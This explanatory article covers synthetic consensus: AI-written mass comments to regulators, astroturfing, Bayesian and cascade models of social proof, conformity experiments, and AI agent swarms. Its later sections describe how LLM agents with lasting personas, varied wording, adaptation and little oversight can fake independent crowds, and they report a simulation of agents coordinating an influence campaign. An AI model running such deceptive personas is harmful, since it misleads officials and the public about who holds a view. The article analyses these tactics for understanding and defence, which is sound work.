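# Synthetic consensus: how AI systems can fake public agreement and stakeholder demand

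## What are synthetic consensus and manufactured stakeholder pressure?

Synthetic consensus is the false appearance that many independent people agree, created by a few operators or machines. Manufactured stakeholder pressure is faked demand addressed to a decision-maker in the name of people with a stake in the decision, such as residents, customers or shareholders. Both practices are older than artificial intelligence (AI), but AI systems can now write the messages these campaigns need, and increasingly post them too.

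In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, voted seven to five against a proposal for fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, the emails came through a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders and got five answers. Two people had sent a message, and three knew nothing about one. The district acknowledges that five answers are far too few to estimate how many of the emails were genuine, and nobody has established the number.

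### What is false in a false consensus

Sending 20,000 emails in support of a view can mislead the recipient about how many people hold it, who they are, whether they reached it independently, and whether they agreed to have their names used. One person may post under forty names. A lobbyist may write as a nurse. One sponsor may pay forty real people to follow a script and pose as strangers to one another. A campaign may also use a real person's name without asking.

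Identity matters more in manufactured stakeholder pressure, because the decision-maker cares about people's standing as well as their numbers. A city council wants to hear from its own residents, and a company from people who actually buy its products. *The astroturfing industry* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes a study of paid "grassroots lobbyists" whose campaigns go beyond ordinary lobbying by showing officials an organised constituency behind the client's concern. Much of that trade recruits real people and is honest about how many there are, whereas manufactured pressure presents officials with a constituency that doesn't exist.

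Synthetic consensus and manufactured stakeholder pressure overlap, but each can occur without the other. A network of accounts that makes a fringe opinion look normal on social media creates a synthetic consensus even if no decision is pending. Manufactured pressure can work in private. For example, the public may never see the emails sent to a board, and only the board members need to believe they are genuine.

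### Where the term comes from

The phrase "synthetic consensus" seems to have entered this debate in May 2025, in the preprint *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025). They described synthetic consensus as the immediate effect of AI swarms, which are groups of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to responses and need little human oversight. They argued that it exploits social proof, people's habit of treating others' apparent opinions as evidence of what is right.

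The journal *Science* published a revised version, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), under the same title on 22 January 2026. It gives a formal, point-by-point definition of a swarm but explains synthetic consensus by describing how it forms. Swarms may seed the same narratives in largely unconnected communities and like the resulting posts, "creating an illusion of majority agreement". A "chorus of seemingly independent voices" then looks like grassroots agreement across party lines. The Max Planck Society's press release on the paper, *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, describes this more plainly as the illusion that "everyone is saying this".

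The *Science* version is also more cautious than the 2025 preprint, which described the illusion as arising "within days". It omits that timing and makes its claims about harm conditional on how platforms rank, moderate and earn money from posts. So the paper's account of what swarms will do is largely a forecast. The concept of synthetic consensus doesn't depend on that forecast, because people can fake a crowd without a swarm.

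### Why this differs from disinformation

Van Raemdonck and Meyer, following European policy reports, define disinformation as information that is "false and deliberately created to harm". A synthetic consensus need not contain disinformation. Suppose every email to the South Coast board had said only that replacing a gas furnace with an electric one can mean costly work on the house, and suppose this is true. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but the board could still be wrong about how many residents had complained.

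*Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework on this point. It separately assesses whether the content shows a lack of care for evidence, whether the actors are inauthentic, whether their interactions show coordination, and whether anyone has disclosed all this to the audience. Coordinated accounts, it notes, can distort how popular a view seems without altering any content. Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, argues in *When consensus becomes cheap*, written under the name baronca, that false information is meant to change what people believe about reality, while manufactured consensus is meant to change what they believe about other people.

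Some philosophers would not accept the contrast between synthetic consensus and disinformation. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami discuss Don Fallis's argument that true statements can be disinformation if they mislead, as when Saint Athanasius truthfully told his pursuers that the man they wanted was not far away. On that wider definition, synthetic consensus is a kind of disinformation because it creates a false belief about the crowd. The disagreement is partly about the word, but on either definition, checking whether the claims are true will not reveal whether the people making them are real.

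### Astroturfing and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

The older name for much of this is astroturfing, an organised campaign disguised as spontaneous grassroots support. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) retell the usual story of the word's origin in *Inauthentic Authenticity*. In 1985 the Texan senator Lloyd Bentsen received many letters against his plan to raise taxes on alcohol, and dismissed them as "generated mail", AstroTurf (a brand of artificial grass) rather than grass roots. They are not sure the story is accurate, and they point out that it leaves open who produced the letters. The word would apply whether the alcohol lobby wrote and posted the letters itself, paid others to do so, or gave citizens a text to sign and mail, though these are very different acts.

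Alloing and colleagues found that scholars still disagree about what counts as astroturfing, though most accept that it involves an intent to make grassroots support look larger than it is. Alloing and colleagues sort cases by whether the sponsor is open about its role and whether the participants are what they appear to be. Friends of Glass, which presented itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass bottles, had real supporters, but a public relations agency ran it for the bottle manufacturers. In a batch of tweets against unionisation at Amazon, the company's interest was plain, but it was unclear whether the accounts belonged to real employees. Friends of Glass is astroturfing by most definitions, but it is a weak example of synthetic consensus because its supporters were real and sincere. Synthetic consensus also extends beyond grassroots support, since an operator could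 fake agreement among doctors or economists.

The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Coordinated inauthentic behavior* credits Facebook with coining the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that work together to misrepresent themselves or artificially boost content, with fake accounts at the centre of the operation. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now reserves the term for sophisticated operations that rely on false identities and use adversarial methods to escape detection or look authentic. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy applies "agnostic of content or ideology", so an inauthentic network breaks the rule even if its statements are accurate. But the term describes conduct that may serve harassment as well as false agreement, and Meta's rule covers only Meta's services, so it doesn't apply to messages sent to a regulator.

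### How much of the work the AI does

Reports of "AI-generated" public opinion run together several quite different uses of the technology. Most involve a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write, converse and follow instructions. Some involve an AI agent, a system usually built on an LLM that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or an account. An agent or a human operator may post behind a persona, an invented identity with a name, a history and a manner of speaking. Four levels of automation are worth keeping apart:

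1. **AI drafts for a person.** Someone with a view or a complaint asks a chatbot to word it, then sends the result. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over requests for environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email after a run of long and sometimes inaccurate AI-written submissions. The office told TheStory.ie, in *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), that it had no evidence of a risk from automated appeals. Each appeal also costs €50. The nuisance came from people using AI to write.

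2. **AI writes and a person sends.** A campaign has a model produce the messages, and a human submits them. That human may be a supporter pressing a button or an operator pasting text into forty fake accounts. The South Coast emails may belong here, but it remains unclear what the AI did in that campaign.

3. **AI runs accounts under instructions.** Agents post, reply and like, while people set the aim and choose the targets. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, cite a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm of 968 accounts on X impersonating Americans, which the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted in July 2024. They also cite Doublespeed, a company that advertises a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts".

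4. **AI picks targets and tactics itself.** The operator supplies a goal, and the agents work out whom to approach and what persuades them. In their preprint, Schroeder and colleagues expected people to go on steering swarms in the near term, with self-optimising ones to follow. As late as October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, described the full capabilities of such swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

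The scale measures how much human labour a campaign uses, not how honest it is. One person with a chatbot can write forty letters under forty invented names, which is fraud at the lowest level of automation. At higher levels, a campaign needs fewer people for each voice that the audience hears. Baronchelli's essay centres on the resources needed to fake broad agreement because this used to require an organisation, which limited how often it could be done.

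### Four hard cases

The definitions are useful only if they can classify difficult cases. The table lists four such cases, with what a recipient would ordinarily assume about the senders in each and whether that assumption is true.

| Case | Number of people | Independence | Identity | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter that real members sign | True | Limited, and visibly so | True | True |
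| AI-drafted letter that its signatory read and approved | True | True | True | True |
| Letter in a real person's name without consent | False | False | False | False |
| A thousand personas that one operator runs | False | False | False | Nobody to ask |

Form letters are not deceptive, because readers can see from the identical wording that the senders did not each come up with the argument independently. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, counts such letters among "mass comments" and says that widespread participation is not a problem in itself. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) suggests that organisers could file one comment with many signatures.

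An LLM can remove that clue by rewording the organiser's letter a thousand ways. The members are still real and may still have agreed, so the number of supporters is right, but the letters now look as if a thousand people each wrote their own. The company behind the South Coast emails offers tools for making custom letters of this sort. This is less deceptive than inventing the members, and campaigners might reply that they are only helping supporters to sound like themselves. That reply holds if each supporter chose what the letter says, but is much weaker if the variation serves only to hide the template.

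An AI-drafted letter that its signatory has read and approved deceives nobody about who holds the view. The ACUS definitions handle such letters badly, because they class a comment as computer-generated if software produced its substance, and ACUS advises agencies to flag computer-generated comments where they can identify them. Taken literally, that advice would give a resident who used a chatbot the same label as a program that files comments for nobody. In their *Science* paper, Schroeder and colleagues allow that personal AI tools might broaden civic engagement by helping people who lack time or fluency in the language, provided that the use is clearly disclosed and involves no impersonation. The disclosure condition is debatable, since few people expect a citizen to mention that a friend or a lawyer helped with a letter. The signatory's approval matters more, because someone who clicks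 "send" on a text without reading it has perhaps agreed to be counted but has not made the arguments in it. Even when the signatory has read and approved the letter, the recipient loses some information, because a long letter no longer shows that its sender cared enough to spend an evening on it.

Sending a letter in a real person's name without their consent is deceptive, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Firms working for a broadband industry campaign did this to consumers in the 2017 US consultation on net neutrality, without needing an LLM, as Axios reported in *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The letter is deceptive even if the person named would have agreed with it, because it falsely indicates that they chose to take part. ACUS adds that false attribution also harms the person impersonated, and that it misleads most when the supposed author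 claims first-hand knowledge.

The thousand personas are the plainest case of synthetic consensus. Their operator may believe every word, and every word may be true, but the audience sees a thousand people holding a view that only one person holds. In the framework of Malkamäki and colleagues, fake actors who coordinate in secret are "likely" to amount to strategic misrepresentation even when the content is sound, and "definitely" do so when it is not. A researcher who openly announces a simulation with a thousand invented citizens misleads no one. Hiding one's name does not create synthetic consensus either, because a dissident who posts under one false name still counts as one person. Malkamäki and colleagues accept that people under a totalitarian regime may have to conceal who they are, and see no misrepresentation in that unless the anonymous speaker pretends to be somebody else.

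## Why does apparent agreement sway people who have heard no new argument?

A thousand emails that make the same argument may contain more evidence than one, even though they contain no more reasoning. Each sender might have checked the claim or lived with the problem, so their agreement is informative. Taking account of it, a habit known as social proof, is usually sensible, and people who never did so would make worse decisions.

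Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. Under informational influence, a person treats the group's view as evidence of what is true. Under normative influence, they want its approval or fear standing out. An official who reads emails alone is mostly open to informational influence, while someone posting under their own name in a hostile thread is open to both.

### When a crowd is good evidence

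Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person who comments on it is right 60% of the time. A person is then 1.5 times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false (0.6 divided by 0.4), so by Bayes' rule the reader should multiply the odds that it is true by 1.5. Each further independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. Ten endorsements, each only 60% reliable, raise the odds to about 58 to 1 (1.5 to the tenth power), which is 98% confidence.

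If one operator speaks through all ten voices, the reader has heard from one source and should be at most 60% confident in the claim. Even 60% assumes that the operator looked into the matter and reported honestly. An operator paid to support the claim would do so whether or not it was true, so the ten voices should leave the reader at 50%.

Readers seldom know which situation they are in, and a small suspicion ought to matter a great deal. Suppose the reader starts with a 1% suspicion that all ten voices belong to an operator who would back the claim regardless. The right level of confidence then falls from 98% to about 61%. The drop is so steep because ten independent people who are each right 60% of the time will all back a true claim only about 0.6% of the time, whereas a paid operator produces unanimity every time. Perfect agreement among middling judges is itself a reason to suspect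 a common source. (The sum assumes that the reader sees everyone who was asked. If people who disagree simply don't write in, unanimity is less suspicious, but it is also worth less.)

People don't seem to reliably discount agreement that rests on a single source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) gave participants several articles that supported the same conclusion. Participants were about as confident in the conclusion when the articles all relied on one primary source as when they drew on different ones.

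This arithmetic doesn't apply when a decision-maker only wants to know how many people want something. If a thousand residents all took their opinion of gas furnaces from one newsletter, their agreement is poor evidence about furnaces, but a thousand residents still object. Manufactured stakeholder pressure therefore does damage mainly by counting people who don't exist or never agreed. On a factual claim, real people can also mislead if they share a source.

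### Counting independent voices

Most real crowds lie somewhere between ten independent strangers and one operator posing as ten people. Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent voices. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, by Clemen and Winkler (1985), showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller set of independent ones. The size of that smaller set depends on how strongly the sources' errors are correlated.

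The usual formula comes from comparing two averages. If *n* people each give an estimate with variance *v*, and their estimates are independent, the average has variance *v*/*n*. If any two estimates have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*, which is larger. Asking how many independent people would give the same variance yields, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets out:

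effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The effective number of independent voices cannot exceed 1/*r*, however large *n* becomes. A thousand voices with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

| Average correlation *r* | 10 voices | 1,000 voices | 20,000 voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 99.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
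| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of nine AI models that judged the same material. Their average correlation was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more equally correlated models could not have raised that number above about 2.6.

Accounts run by a single operator have a correlation close to 1, however differently they phrase things. Using an LLM to reword their messages makes the accounts look less correlated without changing the actual correlation.

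The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to votes. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, a majority of independent voters who are each right more than half the time becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. At a correlation of 0.1, the formula makes those 101 voters equivalent to about nine independent ones, whose majority would be right only 73% of the time. But the majority's reliability depends on the pattern of copying as well as the amount. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes a crowd in which everyone copies the same voice on one decision in ten and decides independently on the rest. That crowd has the same average correlation of 0.1, but its majority would be right about 94% of the time.

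Crowds judge well when their members know something and make different mistakes. Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, sets a fairly modest standard: a crowd is wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than that of a member picked at random. Both shared bias and lost independence affect how far a crowd beats that standard. Contact between members is enough to make them lose independence, even when no opinions are faked. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students to estimate quantities over several rounds. Those who could see the others' guesses moved closer together and grew more confident, but their average did not become more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues fear that AI swarms would make this worse, because real people might overrate an artificial consensus and add real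 support by repeating it.

### How a few early voices can decide the outcome

People usually give their opinions one after another, and later speakers can see what earlier ones chose. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models how this can lead to an informational cascade, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on what they privately know.

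In the simplest version, people queue up to adopt or reject something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint that is right with probability *p*, say 60%. Each can see the choices of everyone ahead, but not their hints. The names below come from *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a later review by the same three economists and Omer Tamuz. The rule for breaking ties comes from the 1992 paper.

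1. Ann has nothing but her hint, so she follows it. Suppose she adopts. Everyone behind her now knows that her hint was good.
2. Bob adopts if his hint is good too. If it is bad, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin. Suppose he adopts.
3. Carol may have a bad hint. It cancels Ann's good one, which leaves Bob's choice as weak evidence in favour, since a good hint would certainly have made him adopt and a bad one only half the time. So Carol adopts whatever her hint is.
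4. Dan realises that Carol would have adopted anyway, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the position she was in, and he adopts. So does everyone after him.

Two initial rejections produce a cascade of rejection in the same way. If Ann and Bob choose differently, their choices cancel out, and Carol decides as if she were first in the queue.

With hints that are right 60% of the time, the queue settles on the wrong choice about 37% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who ignored everybody else. A queue of a million people therefore does barely better than one person alone, although their combined hints would make the right choice almost certain. Nearly everyone's hint goes unused, even though each person in the model makes the best choice they can from what they see and nobody is trying to fit in.

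If an operator takes the places of Ann and Bob, two false adoptions are certain to start the cascade, however many people are behind them. If the product is bad, the chance of error rises from 37% to 100%. One false voice is enough if the others believe it is better informed, because the 1992 paper also proves that when the best-informed person goes first, everyone else copies. The paper concludes that someone promoting a useful innovation, such as better sanitation in a village, should start with community leaders. A dishonest campaign could follow the same advice by inventing a doctor, which need not cost much more than inventing a neighbour.

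The model also explains why such a consensus might collapse easily. Only the first couple of choices carried information, so even a public announcement slightly less reliable than one person's hint can break a cascade that millions have joined. Suspicion can also break it, because Carol should go back to following her own bad hint if she thinks there is more than about one chance in nine that Ann and Bob are both plants.

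How far this applies online depends on what people can see. The cascade needs a coarse choice, such as adopt or reject, and hints of limited strength. It weakens if people can express shades of confidence or if some of them have overwhelming evidence, and it disappears if everyone can see the hints themselves. Signature counts, star ratings and download totals fit the model fairly well. A long discussion in which people give their reasons fits it less well, though someone who only skims the thread to see which side is winning is again relying on a count.

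### Conformity in the laboratory

The most famous experiment on agreement used a task so easy that people had no good reason to follow the group. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested 123 male college students, one at a time, each in a group whose other members he had secretly coached. Each student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People who did the task alone were more than 99% accurate. On 12 of the 18 trials, the coached members all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real subject spoke next to last.

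*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that subjects facing the group gave the wrong answer in 37% of these trials; other accounts of Asch's work put the figure nearer a third. Most answers were therefore independent, and Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* notes that about a quarter of the participants never conformed.

Asch also varied the number of opponents each subject faced. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives error rates of 2.8% against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, with no further increase as more opponents were added. A single dissenter siding with the subject cut conformity by about 80%. If that holds outside the laboratory, an operator gains more from silencing the one person who objects than from adding a fortieth supporter.

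It is less clear that Asch changed anyone's mind. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* points out that the experiment can reveal only a limited amount about private opinion, because many of the subjects who yielded said afterwards that they had gone along in public while knowing the majority was wrong. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what people will say in front of a group than to what a regulator will conclude from a pile of letters. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* reports that replications have had mixed success and cites the criticism that the set-up resembles nothing in real life.

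*The power of social influence*, a more recent replication with 210 participants, addresses some of these worries. It found an error rate of 33% on the lines, similar to Asch's. When the researchers paid for correct answers, the rate fell to 25%, so the effect weakened but remained. On political statements, which had no right or wrong answer, participants followed the group 38% of the time.

### Planted popularity

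Most people who encounter a crowd's opinion online see it as a number, such as a download count. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided into eight "worlds", and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

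Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so a song's quality could not explain why it did well in one world and badly in another. Showing listeners the download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. One song that ranked 26th when people chose without seeing the counts came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

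Those counts were accurate. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested false ones by showing new participants an inverted ranking, with the least popular songs at the top. Many songs kept the popularity the false ranking gave them, though the very best climbed back over time. Participants who saw the inverted ranking also downloaded less music overall, perhaps because the songs the site seemed to recommend put them off.

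In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor describe an experiment on a real news-sharing site. Over five months, the site gave randomly chosen comments a single false upvote or downvote when they were posted, and left most of its 101,281 comments alone. A planted upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised the final score by 25% on average. Planted downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers voted the comments back up. Readers followed the planted upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in every topic.

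This is perhaps the most useful of the classic results for judging synthetic consensus, because the users did not know they were in an experiment and had no group watching them. One fake vote had a measurable effect, roughly what one would expect from an early signal under the cascade model. But an upvote takes almost no effort, and a higher score for a comment doesn't mean that anyone changed their view of the subject. Whether real influence campaigns shift beliefs is a separate question with its own field evidence.

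### Minorities that look like majorities

A minority can change what the rest of a group does. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members saw a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning money if the names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in confederates who always proposed a different one. The new name took over only when confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more.

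The 25% figure doesn't generalise well to other settings. Players in this game had no reason to prefer one name to another, and they earned money by matching whatever the others did, whereas homeowners aren't paid to agree with their neighbours about furnaces. In the team's own model, the threshold also varies with conditions such as how many past rounds people remember. The experiment does show that a committed minority can overturn a settled convention quite suddenly, and that a slightly smaller one can fail completely.

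An operator can also make a minority look like a majority by choosing where in a network to place a few accounts. Suppose ten people each follow only the same two popular accounts, and those two hold a view that none of the ten holds. All ten see unanimous support for a view that only two of the twelve hold. *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2016) illustrates this effect with a network of 14 people, three of whom hold an opinion. If the three are the best-connected members, everyone else sees the opinion among at least half of their contacts, but if the three are less connected, nobody else does. This can happen without anyone lying, but a fake account with many followers would exploit it.

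People's beliefs about the majority may then affect who speaks. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann (1974), in *The Spiral of Silence*, argued that people watch which opinions are gaining ground and fall silent when they think theirs is losing, because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the other side look stronger, which silences more people. A fake crowd could start such a spiral without persuading anyone. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski (2018) pooled dozens of studies in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* and found weak support for the mechanism, with a correlation of only about 0.1 between seeing support for one's opinion and being willing to voice it.

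Simulations tend to give more dramatic results. In *Are Social Bots a Real Threat?* (2019), Björn Ross and colleagues modelled a spiral of silence in a polarised network. They found that bots making up 2% to 4% of the network could be enough to decide which side seemed to prevail in two out of three cases. However, programmers choose how readily simulated people fall silent, and the survey evidence suggests that real people are harder to silence.

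### When the agreeing voices are machines

Older studies disagreed on whether machines can exert this pressure. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two versions of Asch's experiment with robots, only one of which found significant conformity. Experiments with LLMs have since given a clearer, though still patchy, answer.

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) is the clearest test of whether numbers alone sway people. In the study, 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents, who presented the same content regardless of their number. Groups of agents moved opinions more than a single agent did, and participants reported feeling pressure to align with the majority. Five agents had no more effect than three, which is similar to Asch's finding about the size of the opposition.

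Unanimous opposition can also sway people more than a lone opponent does. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in Britain and the United States chatted with three agents over four rounds. Either all three agents opposed the participant throughout, only one did, or a lone opponent gradually won over the other two. On factual questions, united opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest, and halfway through it had also made people more confident than a lone opponent had. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. The group that gradually came round raised confidence more slowly, but by the end its effect was larger than the lone opponent's. People may have read the agents' changes of mind as accumulating evidence, though the underlying information had not changed.

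Tsuchiya and Baba got similar results when 348 people in Japan made predictions with help from advisers that were openly AI. Participants guessed, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. They made a first guess, saw the answers of one, three or five AI systems that were each right 70% of the time, and then made a final decision. Small panels improved accuracy, but larger ones brought no further gain. Strong agreement within a panel made people rely on it too much, and one dissenting system reduced the pressure to conform. A more human manner made the systems seem more useful on some tasks, but on average it did not increase conformity.

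*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that a single artificial voice produced nearly as much conformity as a human group when it gave reasons. The researchers gave moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. Some faced six confederates on a video call who all gave the same unpopular answer. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system, which gave either a bare answer or an answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On a scale where lower scores mean more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the human group, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that did not. The result shows that an openly artificial adviser can sway moral choices, but participants who heard reasons also heard a new argument, so only the bare-answer condition isolates the effect of the AI's opinion.

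### Whether a label helps

In several of these experiments, people were swayed by sources they knew or believed were artificial. Larger studies of single messages also suggest that knowing a message came from an AI does not make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared participants who were told that an AI had written a policy message with others who were told that a human had. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but the two groups' support for the policy changed by statistically indistinguishable amounts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found the same for conversations. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 after an unlabelled chat and by 13.1 after a labelled one, even though 98% of those who saw the label remembered it. Telling people that the chatbot was meant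 to persuade them did reduce its effect.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that readers rated a news article about a proposed policy as less accurate when it carried an AI label. The label also reduced their interest in the policy but did not change their support for it.

These labelling studies tested one message or one chatbot at a time, so their results should not be extended to crowds, where there is reason to expect a different effect. An argument is equally good whether a person or a machine wrote it, so a reader who ignores the label "AI-generated" may be right to do so. But the weight of apparent agreement depends on how many people hold the view, and learning that software wrote ten comments does not tell the reader whether they represent ten people or one. In the Bayesian example, confidence falls from 98%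 to 60% when the reader learns that the voices share an operator, which a label about authorship does not reveal. A label such as "these ten accounts have one owner" would reveal it, but the experiments above did not test one.

### Crowds that people distrust

People conform more to their own group than to outsiders. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which is mainly about conformity among AI models, cites human conformity rates of 58% towards a person's own group and 8% towards a group of outsiders. This helps explain why operators put so much effort into personas. Residents may give far more weight to forty opponents of a local plan who seem to live on their streets than to forty who are strangers.

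A fake crowd can also backfire when people become suspicious. When the agents in Lee and Lee's experiment sounded repetitive, scripted or unresponsive, participants often inferred that the agents were acting together, and held their original opinion more firmly. An agent that suddenly changed sides without explanation could have the same effect. Crude astroturfing probably often fails for this reason. Agents that respond to what people say, each in its own style, would remove some of the cues that people use to detect coordination.

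People's distrust of AI agents may fade as the agents make up more of a group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 24 in which people and LLM agents described an abstract shape to one another in random pairs for 40 rounds, without ever learning who their partner was. When agents made up half the group or less, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought their partner was an AI. When agents made up 75%, that reluctance reversed and people went along with the agents' way of describing the shape, but they were less happy with the result than people in mostly human groups.

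The reversal rests on only six human participants per group, and describing a shape is very different from taking sides on a tax. The agents also weren't told to push a particular description. When they made up a third of the group, they mostly disrupted agreement, whereas Centola's human confederates had been able to take over with a quarter. When Chen and colleagues told the agents to stick to their own wording, the group agreed even less, but the agents had much more influence over the ideas in the descriptions that emerged. The loss of agreement would be a drawback for an operator who needs the crowd to look united.

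## What can AI agents do that older bot networks could not, and what have they been caught doing?

Older bot networks could easily produce the agreement a fake crowd needs, but they were bad at making it look spontaneous. Their software followed fixed instructions that operators wrote in advance, such as reposting one account or replying with one hashtag. Ballon (2026) points out in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that this repetition made the networks detectable.

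Paid staff write livelier posts than a script does, but each person can run only a limited number of personas. Schroeder and colleagues use the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign to illustrate how cost and human working speed limit such operations. An operator had to choose between many accounts that repeated themselves and a few that could hold a conversation. LLMs weaken that trade-off because they produce varied, responsive text cheaply.

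### What the five features of a swarm add

The definition of an AI swarm in *Science* has five parts: lasting identities with memory, coordination with varied wording, adaptation to feedback, little human oversight, and activity on several platforms. Each helps in a different way to make the accounts seem independent, though one hardly helps at all.

Someone who suspects a commenter is fake can open the profile of an account with a lasting identity and find two years of posts about a dog and a bad commute. An agent with memory is less likely to contradict those posts. Memory also lets an operator place personas in a community long before there is anything to campaign about, so the neighbours already know them by the time a vote comes up.

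Varied wording hides the shared script, as in a reworded form letter. If one opponent of a building plan complains about traffic and another about rents, they seem to have reached the same conclusion independently. Schroeder and colleagues think agents could do this without constant orders, by adapting locally and occasionally synchronising with a central node.

AI agents can adapt in two ways. They can hold a conversation, answering an objection or a joke as a scripted bot can't, and many people would take a sensible reply as proof that they are talking to a person. They can also optimise their messages by trying many versions and keeping those that get a response. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do this faster than any human team could. Optimisation may make a campaign more persuasive, but it could also make the crowd look less independent, because accounts that copy whatever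 works will start to resemble one another.

The fourth feature, reduced human oversight, lowers an operator's costs. An operator who doesn't need to approve every post can run more personas for longer, and needs fewer colleagues who might talk about it afterwards. Reduced oversight doesn't make any single persona look more convincing, because readers can't see how much oversight an account has.

Posting on several platforms exploits readers' assumption that different sites have different users. The same complaint on a neighbourhood forum, under a news story and on X seems to come from three different people. Spreading the posts out also means that no single company sees the whole operation.

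Human operators have done most of these things before on a small scale, and a campaign can have some of the features without the rest. Schroeder and colleagues regard the combination of scale, variety and fast adaptation as new. So far, researchers have studied whether agents can produce that combination mostly in simulations.

### Can agents coordinate without a script?

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a small imitation of X built by researchers at the University of Southern California (USC), the University of Naples and Northwestern University. It had 50 accounts, all running on one LLM, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were influence operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the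 2020 US election. Half of these ordinary users leaned towards the campaign's view and half against it.

Each run lasted 50 rounds. In every round, an account received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from others at random, and could post, repost, comment, like or follow. The researchers compared three conditions and ran each one three times:

- **Common goal:** the operators knew their task but not who else shared it.
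- **Teammate awareness:** they also received the names of the other nine operators.
- **Collective decision-making:** they also reviewed their results every five rounds, and each proposed three recommendations. A separate agent merged these into a ranked list of five and sent it back to the group.

The researchers measured coordination by looking at whom the operators reposted and commented on, what share of the possible links between operators existed (the network's density), and how similar their posts were. To score similarity, software converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as the maximum score.

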